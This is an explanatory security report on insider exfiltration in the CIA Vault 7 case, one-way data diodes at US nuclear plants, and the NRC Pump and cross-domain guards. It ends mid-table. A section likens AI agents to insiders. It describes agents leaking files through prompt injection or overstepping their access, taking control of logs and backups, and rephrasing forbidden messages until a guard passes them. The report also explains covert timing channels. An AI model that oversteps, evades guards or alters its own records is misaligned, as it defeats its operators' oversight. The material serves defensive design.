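The task force concluded with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have DevLAN's "Gold folder", which held the final versions of all the tools and their source code. The folder was better protected than the rest of DevLAN, and at several terabytes, it was harder to export. WikiLeaks had also been publishing older material, even though the newer versions in the folder would have been easier to exploit. The folder is the best evidence in this case that internal barriers can work, although its size may have protected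 it as much as its access controls did.

### The administrator's access

Schulte wrote tools and, for a time, also administered one of the servers and the programs developers used on it. According to prosecutors in *Former CIA Officer Joshua Adam Schulte Sentenced To 40 Years In Prison* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York), the CIA moved him to another branch in March 2016 after disputes with a colleague. In April, they say, he used his administrator powers to give himself control of a project he no longer worked on.

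Jeremy Weber, another developer, soon saw in the log files that Schulte had changed the permissions against orders, and told managers immediately. Weber's testimony is in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2020), the transcript of the first trial, from the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. Managers took away the developers' administrator rights and warned Schulte.

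However, removing Schulte's rights did not close an administrator session he had opened before the change. According to prosecutors, he used it to regain those rights, copy the backups and delete hundreds of log files. Weber testified that not everyone in the group could see all the material that WikiLeaks published, but that Schulte could. DevLAN therefore had some internal divisions, but an administrator could cross them. The backups made this worse by collecting everyone's work in one place.

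It is still unclear how the files left the building. Courthouse News reported that Schulte, who defended himself at the second trial, argued that his workstation's logs showed no external device and that prosecutors had never said what device he had allegedly used. He said the CIA had made him a scapegoat, but the jury convicted him. Missing log entries are weak evidence of innocence if the suspect was able to delete them, which also means that an innocent administrator would have had trouble clearing himself.

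The first jury failed to agree on the main charges against Schulte in 2020, and the second convicted him of espionage and hacking in July 2022. A judge later threw out an obstruction charge but upheld most of the verdict, according to Reuters' *Ex-CIA employee's conviction in big secrets leak is largely upheld* (2023). In February 2024 Schulte received 40 years in prison, mostly for the leak and partly for possessing images of child sexual abuse. The judge said, "We will likely never know the full extent of the damage" (Fortune, 2024).

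Weber described the known damage again in *United States of America v. Joshua Adam Schulte* (2022), in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York. The CIA stopped using DevLAN on the day of the first release, and the FBI took all the equipment attached to it. Developers had to look for spare laptops to start writing code again. They rewrote some of the tools but never recovered certain capabilities. Prosecutors put the cost to the CIA at hundreds of millions of dollars.

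### Controls inside the boundary

An air gap does not restrict what a user inside the network can read, and that user may also have a legitimate way out. Limiting the damage an insider can do requires a second set of controls within the network.

Compartments are the most direct of these. Under the label rules from the 1970s, each file and each user can carry a set of compartments as well as a level such as Secret. A user may read a file only if

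level(file) ≤ level(user) and compartments(file) ⊆ compartments(user).

The second condition requires the user to belong to every compartment the file is in. On a network where everyone has a Top Secret clearance, everyone meets the first condition for every file, so only the second can restrict access. If a file is in no compartment, everyone meets the second condition too. Most of the sensitive tools on DevLAN were in no compartment, so every user could access them unless some other permission protected them.

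The task force recommended dividing knowledge, tools and people into compartments and enforcing a strict need to know. Compartments make it harder for programmers to reuse each other's work. They also give little protection against an administrator who can change their membership, or against anyone who can read a backup that combines them all. Backups therefore need the same divisions as the live files, and the people who control access to a compartment should not work in it.

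When several people share an administrator password instead of having individual credentials, the log shows that an administrator opened a file but not which administrator. Removing one person's access also means changing the password for everybody, and it is easy to miss a copy. Even with individual credentials, an organisation has to close any open sessions when it withdraws someone's rights. The CIA was right to withdraw Schulte's access but didn't withdraw all of it.

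Logs are more reliable if the people they describe can't alter them, so each entry is usually sent immediately to a separate machine that someone else controls. Somebody also has to check the logs. According to the prosecution's opening statement, Schulte missed some log files, which the FBI later used to reconstruct what he had done. Records of the theft had therefore been on the CIA's own machines for almost a year, but nobody was checking for that kind of activity. Good logs would probably have shortened the delay and narrowed the estimate of the loss. They might not have prevented the theft, which took one evening, unless they had triggered an alarm that someone could act on immediately.

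A limit on how much one account can read may slow a theft enough for someone to notice. Suppose the naval supply office has an archive of 500,000 files and lets each account open 1,000 a day. One account would need 500 days to copy the whole archive. The limit would not protect a single sailing date, which a clerk could find in one file. The office would also have to exempt its backup program, which is dangerous because whoever controls that program can read everything.

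Controls on removable media would also have helped, since there seem to have been few other ways to get data out of DevLAN. Such controls can limit the copying of files, but an employee can still remember what was on the screen.

### Is an AI agent like an insider?

Like Schulte, an agent has standing access. If the supply office gives an agent an account on the high side, the agent is already past the boundary, and any harm it does starts with permissions the office gave it. Broad permissions are tempting because the office does not have to work out in advance which files each task will need. A manipulated or mistaken agent can then reach everything its account can, as a disloyal employee could.

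The comparison also holds for the speed and volume of reading, though unusual activity may be harder to spot in an agent than in a clerk. A clerk who suddenly opens thousands of files looks suspicious, but an agent might do so to answer one reasonable question about last year's orders. If the office raises the agent's limit to 20,000 files a day to allow for such questions, copying the archive takes 25 days instead of 500. A limit for each task would work better than a daily one, because a question about food orders gives the agent no reason to open personnel records. Agents can also bring back the problem of shared passwords. If 50 copies of an agent use one account, nobody can tell from the log which copy opened a file or whose request it was handling.

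The comparison with AI agents is weaker on motive. Prosecutors said Schulte acted out of spite, and the task force criticised the CIA for failing to respond in a coordinated way to signs that someone with access had become a risk. An agent can leak a file without any grievance, through prompt injection, overstepping or a mistake, and a manager who watches for resentment will miss all of these. Records of what the agent read and tried to do are more useful, as are tests before it starts work. However, a test covers only the situations that somebody thought to include, and every copy of a model is likely to share any weakness the test missed.

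An agent also can't physically carry data out of the building, as Schulte could. Unless it finds a covert channel, it depends on someone else to move its output across an air gap, so the gap contains an agent considerably better than it contains an employee. This advantage shrinks if staff routinely carry the agent's reports outside without checking them, and it largely disappears if the agent has its own network connection.

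The comparison is weakest on punishment. Schulte's sentence was the longest to date for leaking national defence information outside traditional spying, according to *A record sentence in the 'Vault 7' leak case*, from the US press-freedom group RCFP. Such a sentence may discourage other employees, although Schulte sent classified information to a reporter from jail. Nobody can imprison an agent. Its operator can shut it down or retrain it, but has no good reason to assume that the prospect will deter it as prison might deter a person. The office therefore has to rely more on preventing harm and on holding the people who set the agent's permissions responsible.

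Some precautions are also easier to apply to an agent than to an employee. Weber told the court that CIA officers who can't trust a colleague can't do their daily work. Few people would accept a job in which the employer recorded every action and withdrew all access after each task, but an agent can work under those conditions. The supply office could give the agent the files for one order, keep a full record on a machine it can't reach, and end its session when the order is complete. The office should be much more reluctant to let the agent manage accounts, backups or logs, since the agent would then have the same power over the internal controls that Schulte had.

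## Data diodes at US nuclear power plants

The CIA's isolated network failed because files could leave it. Nuclear plant operators worry more about outsiders reaching the machinery, so a data diode that only lets data out suits them well. *Concerns Pertaining to Uni-Directional Communications (Not Implemented in Software)* (Sampson, 2021), a memo from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), reported that every operating power reactor in the country had committed to using one-way hardware between its protected networks and any external ones.

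### The worm at Davis-Besse

On 25 January 2003, a computer worm called Slammer that was spreading across the internet got into the network of Davis-Besse, a nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer infected machines running Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. Each infected machine sent out so many copies of the worm that they clogged the network, though Slammer did not steal data or alter settings.

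The plant's firewall blocked the port that Slammer used, but the worm got in another way. The operator, FirstEnergy Nuclear, found that a contractor had set up an unprotected connection to the corporate network, according to the news digest OODA Loop (2003). FirstEnergy had also failed to install a Microsoft patch. A SecurityFocus report circulated by the mailing list Information Security News adds that the connection was a T1 line, a type of leased telephone line, that bypassed the firewall. The worm then spread from the corporate network to the plant's operations network.

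Two monitoring systems failed there. The Safety Parameter Display System shows operators the plant's most important measurements on one panel. US plants installed such displays after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The plant process computer collects measurements more generally. According to the NRC's notice to the industry (2003), the display had gone down by 4:50 p.m. and was unavailable for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The process computer had gone down by 5:13 p.m. and was unavailable for 6 hours and 9 minutes.

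The reactor was not in danger. It had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap of the reactor vessel, and the display had an analog backup that the worm couldn't affect. An NRC spokesman told CBS News that operators use the two systems to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but that neither formally counts as safety equipment. The NRC (2003) said in a press release that neither system affects safe operation. According to another OODA Loop (2003) item, the commission said its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have send-only communication.

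The reactor happened to be shut down, but the other reasons would have applied even if it had been running. The operators of a running reactor would still have had to work without their main display for an evening, and the NRC accepted that the losses burdened the staff at Davis-Besse.

The firewall worked, but it guarded only one entrance to the corporate network. The contractor's line was a second entrance, and the plant's network accepted traffic from the corporate network. Replacing the firewall with a diode would not have helped, because the worm would still have entered through the contractor's line. A diode that only let data flow from the plant's network to the corporate network would probably have kept the worm out of the plant, however it had entered the corporate network.

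### The rule and the guide

The NRC's cybersecurity rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.54, dates from 2009. The commission traces the rule to security orders that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001. The first order came almost a year before Slammer, so Davis-Besse was at most one reason for the rule. The rule covers digital systems that serve safety, security or emergency preparedness. Operators must protect these systems against cyberattacks up to the "design basis threat", the NRC's description of the attacker a plant has to withstand. They must also use defence in depth, so that the failure of one measure does not disable a vital function.

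The rule sets goals but does not require a particular device. Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one method that NRC staff accept for meeting the rule. Operators may use other methods, and the NRC also accepts a guide published by the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's association.

The fullest description of the recommended design is in the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the draft of the guide's first revision. It arranges a plant's systems in five levels, one inside another, with Level 4 the most protected. The levels correspond loosely to the physical zones of a plant, which run from the vital area around critical equipment to the public area outside. Level 4 contains the digital equipment for safety and security functions, along with any support system whose compromise would harm them. Data may cross the two innermost boundaries only outward:

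Level 4 → Level 3 → Level 2

Data crossing a boundary between two levels has to pass through a device that enforces the security policy between them. Firewalls and diodes both qualify, but where communication must be one-way, the draft describes hardware enforcement as "the preferred means of implementation", which leaves room for other methods. Its example is a link that does not depend on software, with a transmitter at the higher level and a receiver at the lower one.

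The draft is looser than the original guide in two respects. The original prohibited equipment at a lower level from initiating communication with equipment at a higher one. The draft forbids this by default but permits exceptions if the operator gives a complete justification and a risk analysis. Initiating communication requires sending data, so an exception at either of the two innermost boundaries would seem to conflict with the one-way rule in the same list. The original also called complete digital isolation "the most secure way" to meet many of the requirements and preferred it whenever feasible, while the draft calls it a mechanism for meeting them.

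In March 2021, while the revision was in progress, the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards asked the commission for a stricter requirement. It wanted hardware, not software, to enforce one-way communication wherever a system of high safety significance connects to a less significant one. The committee also wanted reviewers to check this when they assess a reactor's design, because it thought the operating licence stage was too late.

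Sampson's team reviewed the request and advised against it. The team concluded that a mandate would not increase protection, since existing plants had already committed to the hardware and the rule already covered future ones. It also expected one-way hardware to suit some new reactors badly, because their designers were considering remote or autonomous operation. A remote operator has to send commands in, and an outward diode blocks them. The team's argument about existing plants is convincing. For new designs, the committee had a point about timing, because leaving out a two-way connection at the design stage is easier than removing one from a finished plant.

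The NRC published the revised guide in February 2023. According to *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* (Gavrilas, 2023), staff revised it partly to act on that review, by pointing designers to the security features they could build in early. The NRC's notice announcing the guide, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), also mentions lessons from inspections and documented cyberattacks.

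The revision probably changed little at existing plants. Mogavero (2022), in *Comments on Draft Regulatory Guide 5061*, wrote for the Nuclear Energy Institute that operators had finished setting up their cybersecurity programmes by the end of 2017, and that NRC staff did not intend the new text to alter them. He worried that inspectors might apply it anyway. He also asked the NRC to lift its ban on wireless communication for safety systems and allow it with suitable controls. Wireless links would make some equipment easier to monitor, but they can also bypass a diode.

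### Proposed changes in 2026

In June 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its security rules, following a presidential order to reduce unnecessary burdens on the industry. The NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) describes a second revision of Regulatory Guide 5.71 that would remove about 19% of its security controls to concentrate on safety and security rather than general good computing practice. Operators could also take credit for good practices they already follow. The NRC mentions no change to the one-way flows in its account of the proposal. The draft guide is listed in the NRC's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026), released on 23 June.

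The larger change would let applicants for new reactors choose between 10 CFR 73.54 and a newer rule, 10 CFR 73.110, which the NRC wrote for a wider range of reactor technologies. Under the NRC's draft guide to the newer rule, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), an applicant would first work out which accidents or break-ins a cyberattack could cause, then identify the systems involved and give the most critical ones the strongest protection. A small reactor that could release little radiation might therefore need fewer controls than a large one.

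The proposal would also end a separate duty to report cyberattacks to the NRC. No operator has ever made a report under it. Operators have instead reported such incidents through the general procedures for safety and security events, so the lack of reports under this duty is limited evidence of safety.

It is unclear how long the diode will remain central. Remote operation, wireless links and drones do not fit the existing perimeter-based design, according to a report the NRC published on "zero trust", an approach that protects individual users, devices and resources instead of relying on an outer perimeter. Zero-trust checks run in software, so a plant that replaced its diode with them would give up a physical barrier for rules that someone can misconfigure.

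### How a diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic link between two computers, A and B, has two strands. Each computer has a transmitter, which turns data into pulses of light, and a receiver, which turns the pulses back into data. One strand joins A's transmitter to B's receiver, and the other joins B's transmitter to A's receiver. A data diode has only the first strand, with no transmitter on B's side and no receiver on A's, so data can travel only from A to B. The documentation for one commercial product, from the security company OPSWAT, describes a transmit-only component on one side and a receive-only component on the other, joined by an optical cable.

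A firewall, by contrast, has a working path in both directions and uses software to filter traffic. A mistake in its rules or a flaw in its software can open a path the operator meant to close. Changing a diode's settings can't open a reverse path, because the device doesn't have one.

Ordinary network software does not work over a data diode. Before sending data over TCP, the protocol behind most internet traffic, the sender asks to open a connection, the receiver agrees, and the sender confirms. A diode blocks the receiver's agreement, so the sender never sends its data. Scott (2015), in *Tactical Data Diodes in Industrial Automation and Control Systems*, notes that even protocols without this opening exchange usually need replies to work.

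Diode makers solve this by putting a proxy, a computer that stands in for another, at each end. Suppose a plant database needs to send readings to a copy at headquarters:

1. The plant database opens a normal connection to the proxy on its own side, which gives all the replies that the copy at headquarters would have given.
2. This proxy extracts the readings and sends them across the diode in a format that needs no reply.
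3. The proxy on the far side receives them, opens its own normal connection to headquarters and passes them on.

Engineers at headquarters can then query the copy as often as they like without any of their requests reaching the plant.

The nearby proxy confirms each reading to the plant database. This confirmation means only that the proxy has the reading, so the far side may never have received it.

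The proxies account for much of the cost and complexity. Scott assembled a basic one-way link from about $110 worth of ordinary parts, while industrial products cost more than $100,000 in 2015. He thought the industrial price was hard to justify except for the most critical processes. He also found that few makers of industrial control systems had approved diodes for use with their products, which matters to a plant that can't risk an untested connection.

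### Delivery without receipts

On a normal network, the receiver confirms what has arrived, and the sender resends any missing data. The receiver can also signal the sender to slow down. Neither is possible with a diode, because it carries data in only one direction. OPSWAT's *Unidirectional Security Gateway and Data Diode Guide* (2022) states that traditional fibre diodes may have problems with reliable transmission, but OPSWAT sells a competing design.

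The simplest remedy is to send everything twice. Suppose a link loses each packet of data with probability 1 in 10,000, and that every loss is independent of the others. A reading then disappears only if both copies do:

1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 1/100,000,000

A plant that sends 1,000 readings a second sends 86.4 million a day. It would lose about 8,640 of them if it sent each reading once. Sending each one twice would reduce the loss to about one reading a day but double the traffic.

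Parity packets would add 10% to traffic instead of 100%. After every ten packets, the sender adds an eleventh, calculated from those ten so that the receiver can reconstruct any one that is missing. A reading is then lost only if its own packet and at least one of the other ten in the group fail to arrive. The chance of that is about 10 × (1/10,000)², or 1 in 10 million, so the plant would lose about nine readings a day.

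Both calculations assume that losses are independent, but real losses often come in bursts. A receiving computer that falls behind runs out of memory and drops everything that arrives until it catches up. If the second copy follows immediately after the first, the same burst may destroy both. Suppose that whenever the first copy is lost, the second has an even chance of being lost too. The probability of losing a reading is then 1/10,000 × 1/2, or 1 in 20,000. That is 5,000 times the probability from the first calculation, and the plant would lose about 4,320 readings a day.

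The usual solution is to space out the copies. If bursts rarely last more than a second, the sender can wait several seconds before sending the second copy. The operator can also keep the sending rate well below what the receiver can handle, which prevents many bursts. Neither measure helps if the receiving computer is switched off for an hour.

The receiving side must therefore be able to detect losses. If the sender numbers its packets, the receiver can detect that number 5,017 is missing. If the sender also transmits a short message every few seconds, the receiver can tell from silence that something has failed, but not whether it was the plant's equipment, a proxy or the cable. The receiver still can't request a repeat, so staff have to telephone the plant. The sending proxy should keep recent data for this purpose. The Pump, a device for military networks, instead allows controlled acknowledgements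 back across the boundary.

The harm from lost data depends on the kind of data. A missing temperature reading is usually harmless because another follows a second later, but one missing packet can make a large compressed file unusable. An alarm is a single message that has to arrive, so the plant should repeat it until the condition ends. Critical functions such as an emergency stop should not depend on a one-way link, because the sender cannot confirm that the signal arrived.

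### Which way the diode points

The hardware is the same in either direction, but the protection is not.

| | Diode pointing out of a plant | Diode pointing into a classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Main purpose | Integrity and availability | Confidentiality |
| What it stops | Commands and malware entering over the link | Files leaving over the link |
| What it lets through | Any data leaving, including sensitive data | Any data entering, including harmful content |
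| What needs another route | Software updates, remote repairs | Reports, orders, replies |

Davis-Besse lost availability, the ability of a system to keep working when people need it. Scott explains that an outward diode prevents outsiders from using the link to scan, attack or control the plant's network, or to flood it with traffic. They can still read whatever the plant sends. An AI agent that watches for faults could read the same copy of the data from outside without being able to send commands to the plant.

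Plants protect their secrets in other ways. The NRC restricts "safeguards information", which concerns the physical security of nuclear sites, and currently lets companies store it only on standalone computers. Its 2026 proposal would also let authorised people view this information from networked computers, while the files stayed on a protected system. The commission considers the current restriction a significant burden, especially for companies designing new reactors. Software controls would thus replace the air gap around documents, while the one-way link protecting the machinery could stay.

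An inward diode gives a plant much less protection. Scott points out that an attacker could still send an attack through it but would receive no information back, and so would not know whether it had worked. That would hinder an intruder who needs to explore a network step by step, but not one who had prepared everything in advance. Stuxnet could damage centrifuges without instructions from outside, and Slammer needed no reply from the machines it infected.

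Where data has to move both ways, Owl Cyber Defense (2020), which sells diodes, recommends a pair like the hypothetical supply office's, with fixed controls on which types of data may pass each way. Because the pair lets data both in and out, it lacks the guarantee that a single diode gives, and safety depends on how well the controls inspect the content.

### What has gone wrong in public

There seems to be no public case of anyone sending data backward through a hardware diode. As of 2015, Scott knew of no reports that anyone had bypassed or exploited one to create two-way traffic, and Sampson's 2021 review mentions none. Military and nuclear users might keep such an incident secret, so the lack of reports is limited evidence that none has occurred. The physical design is a better reason for confidence, since an attacker would have to make a receiver transmit.

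Government testing supports this. The *Validation Report Tenix Interactive Link Data Diode Device* describes an evaluation of one commercial diode under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for testing security products. After the manufacturer changed the device, the US National Security Agency did the new evaluation because the changes affected evidence required only at EAL7, the scheme's highest level. Such an evaluation covers only the device, so it can't show whether a plant has installed it properly or has other connections.

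Routes around the boundary are the better-documented danger. At Davis-Besse, for example, the contractor's line bypassed a boundary, although it was a firewall and not a diode. According to the 2022 draft guide, a diode alone does not provide adequate protection, because attackers can get around it through the supply chain, portable media, wireless links or physical presence. Portable media are hard to eliminate because staff have to carry in software updates, as they do across an air gap. Under the draft, they may do this if the operator makes sure that the update contains no known malware and has not been altered on the way. A scan for known malware would miss new malware, a limit acknowledged in the draft's discussion of diodes. In comments on a paper about assessing software flaws, the NRC warned that the attacker its rules describe would almost certainly not rely on a single weakness.

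Under the guide, staff look for forgotten connections by starting at each critical device and following every cable to its end, noting indirect connections as well as direct ones. Such a search at Davis-Besse would probably have found the contractor's line if staff had continued it into the corporate network. The search has to be repeated because a contractor can add a new line the following week. Reminders from NRC inspections will become less frequent, since NRC slides describe a change from a cybersecurity inspection every two years to one every three.

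If a plant mistakenly plans for a diode to point the wrong way, the device will work as designed but fail to protect what matters. For example, a plant might install an inward diode to receive updates without carrying in drives by hand. The diode would keep spies from extracting process data through it, but an outsider who compromised the update server could send software straight to the control network.

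The proxies are ordinary computers and can have security flaws. Scott notes that most commercial products rely on Linux servers, which become a potential weakness if nobody keeps them up to date. The risk depends on the diode's direction. With an outward diode, the receiving proxy is the one exposed to the outside. An intruder who took it over could show false readings to engineers at headquarters, who might then give the plant bad advice by telephone, but the intruder could not reach the plant through the diode. With an inward diode, the receiving proxy is inside the protected network and must process whatever arrives. An attacker could exploit a flaw in it to gain access to that network, but would have to work without seeing any results.

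Much of the praise for diodes comes from their sellers. Owl Cyber Defense calls them "the only acceptable technology" for data leaving a nuclear facility, which is stronger than the NRC's own position. Waterfall Security's *Best Practices* lists government and industry recommendations for the "unidirectional gateways" the company makes, including the claim that the Nuclear Energy Institute exempts sites with such protection from 21 of 26 perimeter rules. The sellers also disagree with one another. Owl says the term *unidirectional gateway* was invented for products that fall short of the certification standards for true diodes, whereas Scott uses it for a diode with computers at both ends.

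## Guards between military networks: the Pump and Raise the Bar

A power plant can manage with a diode because most of its data only needs to travel outward, but military networks often need more. A database on a Secret network may have to copy every record from a database on a less secret network, and officers may have to send some information back down to allies who are not cleared for the rest. The US Naval Research Laboratory designed a device called the Pump to copy data upward reliably. Guards handle traffic that somebody has to inspect, including anything sent down from the more secret network.

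### Why receipts can leak

A sender on the low side needs a receipt for each message so that it can resend any that are lost. Kang and Moskowitz (1993), in *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication*, considered two ways of doing without receipts. The high side can read messages directly from the low side's storage, but the low side then gets no indication of which ones it can safely delete. Or the low side can write directly into the high side's storage, but it then gets no notice if a message fails. Both methods obey the Bell–LaPadula rules but can lose data.

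Ordinary receipts solve this problem but open a covert channel. Even if every receipt has the same content, the timing of receipts can leak information. Hostile code on the high side could confirm some messages promptly and others slowly, and an accomplice on the low side could time the receipts and read the pattern as ones and zeros.

While a buffer between the two sides has room, it can accept each message and send the receipt itself, without waiting for the high side. Once it is full, it can't accept another message until the high side removes one, so the low side's wait again depends on how fast the high side works.

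Limiting the number of receipts per second would reduce the leak, but Kang and Moskowitz objected that this would also slow legitimate traffic. They wanted a device that caused almost no slowdown unless someone was misusing it.

### How the Pump works

The Pump sits between the two networks and sends nothing down except receipts. Each message goes through three steps:

1. The low side sends a message. The Pump stores it in its buffer, waits for a randomly chosen time and returns a receipt.
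2. The Pump passes the message to the high side but keeps its own copy.
3. The high side confirms that it has the message, and the Pump deletes the copy. If no confirmation arrives, the Pump sends the message again.

The random waits are not arbitrary. The Pump measures how long the high side took to confirm each of its most recent messages and keeps a moving average of these times. It then sets the random delays so that

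average wait for a receipt on the low side ≈ average of the last *m* response times on the high side.

If receipts came back faster than this, the low side would send messages faster than the high side could take them, and the buffer would fill up. If they came back more slowly, the buffer would empty and both sides would waste time waiting.

The averaging also weakens any signal. Suppose the high side normally sends each confirmation in 10 milliseconds and the Pump averages the last 100. If hostile code delays one confirmation to 110 milliseconds, the average rises only from 10 to 11 milliseconds. The low side would have to detect that one-millisecond change among random delays that are typically much larger. To raise the average to 20 milliseconds, the code would have to delay ten of the 100 confirmations to 110 milliseconds each. This adds one second of delay in total, and the higher average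 slows the code's later signals.

Kang and Moskowitz drew the delays from an exponential distribution, in which short delays are common and longer ones are increasingly rare. A distribution with a fixed maximum would have been less safe, because any delay beyond that maximum must have come from the high side and would be a clear signal. A working device still has to time out eventually, but the designer can set that limit far beyond the usual delays.

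#### What it gains and what still leaks

A receipt from the Pump, like one from a diode's proxy, means only that the device has the message. But the Pump also receives acknowledgements from the high side, so it can resend anything that fails to arrive. Kang and Moskowitz proposed numbering the messages and keeping the buffer in storage that survives a power cut, so that after a crash the Pump could deliver the messages it was holding and recognise any that the low side had sent twice. If the high side stops working, the buffer fills and the receipts stop, which signals the low side to stop sending, whereas a sender on a diode would carry on and lose everything it sent.

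Some information still gets through, because the low side can detect a lasting change in the high side's speed. Kang and Moskowitz calculated upper limits for this leak. If a message and its receipt take at least a time *T*, and the Pump's buffer holds *n* messages, the limits are

ordinary receipts: 1/*T* bits per unit of time

the Pump: 1/(*nT*) bits per unit of time.

For example, if *T* is one millisecond and the buffer holds 100 messages, ordinary receipts could leak up to 1,000 bits a second and the Pump up to 10. At 10 bits a second, a one-megabyte document would take more than nine days to leak, but a 256-bit encryption key would take 26 seconds. These are worst cases, so the real rate would probably be lower. The Pump's limit is not fully proved. Kang and Moskowitz examined three ways of exploiting the receipts, judged that combining them would not help much, and left simulations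 for later work.

A bigger buffer lowers the limit, so its size matters for security as well as speed. In a later paper, Moskowitz and Kang found that a standard queueing model underestimated how much buffer space the Pump needs. They again accepted that the receipts form a covert channel, but argued that the random delays keep it within a specified bound.

#### From paper to hardware

The Pump took more than ten years to become a product. According to *The Pump*, a slide presentation by Kang, Moskowitz and Chincheck, the laboratory began the work to copy data from low databases to high ones, and finished the hardware version in January 2004. It had one processor facing each network and a battery that let it save undelivered messages if the power failed. About 60 were in use when they wrote, and the price to US defence customers was $3,000. The lessons they listed included the need for patient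 customers and for money to cover the gap between research and a certified product.

Application-specific code ran outside the Pump, in separate software called wrappers. Confidentiality depended only on the Pump, so a fault in a wrapper could not open a path from the more sensitive network to the less sensitive one. This separation made the Pump simpler to assess and let it carry data for many programs.

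Because the Pump is so simple, it does not check the content it passes. A malicious file can travel up through it as easily as through an inward diode, and the sender also gets confirmation that it arrived. The high side also cannot use the Pump to send a report down. Kang and Moskowitz left such releases out of their paper, and they require a different mechanism.

### The stages of a guard

*Security Test and Evaluation of Cross Domain Systems*, Loughry's 2014 doctoral thesis at Oxford, describes how people did a guard's job before it was automated. An operator read a message from one network, threw a switch and retyped it into the other, sometimes with changes. This was too slow for the large coalition in the 1991 Gulf War, so commanders connected networks that were supposed to stay apart, and some classified information spilled. The US military then developed Radiant Mercury, which Loughry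 calls the first automated device of this kind. Its testers took extraordinary care because it was so unusual to let a machine decide what to release.

A modern guard breaks up the operator's work into stages. The list below follows a food order as it leaves the hypothetical supply office, using the functions that the Australian Signals Directorate describes:

1. **End the incoming connection.** The guard accepts the order as if it were the supplier's own server, then closes the connection. It passes on content and discards the network traffic that carried it.
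2. **Parse the content.** The guard separates the order into its fields. If it finds one file inside another, it takes out the inner file and examines that separately.
3. **Check the format.** Each field has to fit a written description of what the office allows, such as a product code from a list or a whole number from 1 to 1,000. The guard blocks anything else.
4. **Rebuild the message.** The guard writes a new order from the values it has checked and throws away the original.
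5. **Decide on release.** A rule or a person determines whether this order may go to this supplier.
6. **Record and send.** The guard logs what it received, what it decided and what it sent, and opens a new connection to the supplier.

Real products may arrange these stages differently. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests converting a file to a standard form before the format check, which also lets the check catch faults in the conversion.

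The format check uses a list of what is allowed. The alternative is to search for forbidden content, such as ship names or the word "Secret". These searches catch careless mistakes, but someone who wants to get information out can choose other words. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that these searches won't stop malicious attempts on their own.

Rebuilding a file removes hidden data that the format check may miss. For example, the lines of a purchase order with 20 different items can be arranged in about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ ways, so their sequence alone could carry about 61 bits. If the guard always sorts the lines by product code, it removes those 61 bits without losing anything the supplier needs. Rebuilding also removes data hidden in extra spaces, unused fields and a document's editing history. Rebuilding pictures and other complex files may involve deliberately losing some detail, so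 users need to know that the file that arrives may differ from the one they sent.

#### The release decision

The release stage is the hardest to automate because a correctly formatted order can still reveal a secret. For fixed-format messages, the Australian Signals Directorate recommends a classification field, which the guard compares with what the destination may receive. This check is quick and reliable if the label is right, but it can't detect a wrong label, such as a Secret delivery date that a clerk marked as Unclassified.

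For other material, a person may have to approve each release. The Australian Signals Directorate wants reviewers who know the subject and a process that shows them any hidden content. Otherwise, a reviewer might approve a document without seeing its editing history. If the approval happens on the high side, before the document reaches the guard, the guard needs evidence, such as a digital signature, that nobody has changed the document since.

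#### Rejections and failures

If outsiders learned exactly why a guard blocked their files, they could work out its rules. The Australian Signals Directorate therefore advises against giving the low side any security-related feedback. Staff on the high side do need to know when an order failed because of a wrong product code. But if the sender is an AI agent, detailed reasons could help it rephrase a forbidden message until one version passes. The office could give the agent only a short reason and refer repeated failures to a person.

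When part of a guard fails, the guard should normally block everything until someone repairs it. Loughry notes that many guards must shut down if they run out of room for their logs. Shutting down protects secrets but interrupts the service, and the Australian Signals Directorate accepts that some organisations may consider availability more important. Those organisations should have an alert and another approved way to send urgent data.

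### Independent checks and no way around them

A guard that relies on one filter lets through whatever that filter misses. Suppose a filter misses one forbidden message in 100. If a second filter has the same miss rate and its mistakes are unrelated to the first's, only one forbidden message in 10,000 will get past both. But if both filters use the same software to read files, a flaw in that software may hide the same content from both, and the second filter would then add almost no protection.

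Even the figure of one in 10,000 holds only if forbidden messages are more or less random. An attacker looks for a message that gets through, so a weakness shared by two filters matters more than how often each one fails. This is why the Australian Signals Directorate recommends using different operating systems and software along the path in larger systems. It also recommends resetting the filters for complex files between sessions, so that a malicious file that takes control of a filter can't affect the next user's data. However, using different products gives staff more to learn and update, and the Directorate also wants guards to be as simple as possible.

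The guard that Loughry studied passed each outgoing message through two processes. The first removed what the recipient was not allowed to see. The second, an "output guard" with its own rules, checked the content and format of the result. Loughry compares this to the rule that two people must be present to open a bank vault. The same developer wrote both processes, and they ran on the same computer, so they protected better against a mistake in one set of rules than against a flaw in the operating system.

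Independent checks are useful only if every message has to go through all of them. A software controller can send each message from one filter to the next, but a fault in the controller might let a message skip a filter. A physical arrangement is harder to defeat if each filter's only output is a one-way link to the next, because a message then can't skip a filter.

Encryption can also prevent inspection, because a filter can't read an encrypted file. The guard therefore has to decrypt every encrypted file or refuse it. Decryption makes the guard a more attractive target, since it briefly holds readable copies of everything that crosses.

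An administrator could also bypass a guard. On the CIA's development network, one person with administrator powers could reach the backups and delete logs. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends having different people run the firewalls, filters and logs, so that no single person can change the whole path between networks.

### What a permitted message can carry

The amount of information that a message can carry depends on how many different messages the guard would accept. If it would accept *N*, each message can carry up to

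log₂ *N* bits.

A yes/no answer carries 1 bit. A choice among 1,024 codes carries 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. A page of free text has about 3,000 characters. If the guard allows 64 different characters in each position, each character can carry 6 bits and the page can carry 6 × 3,000 = 18,000 bits. A page that must also read like ordinary English can carry less, but even at one bit per character it would carry 3,000 bits.

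The table compares how many messages it would take to move a day of the year (nine bits) and a one-megabyte file (eight million bits).

| Permitted message | Bits per message | Messages for a date | Messages for a one-megabyte file |
|---|---|---|---|
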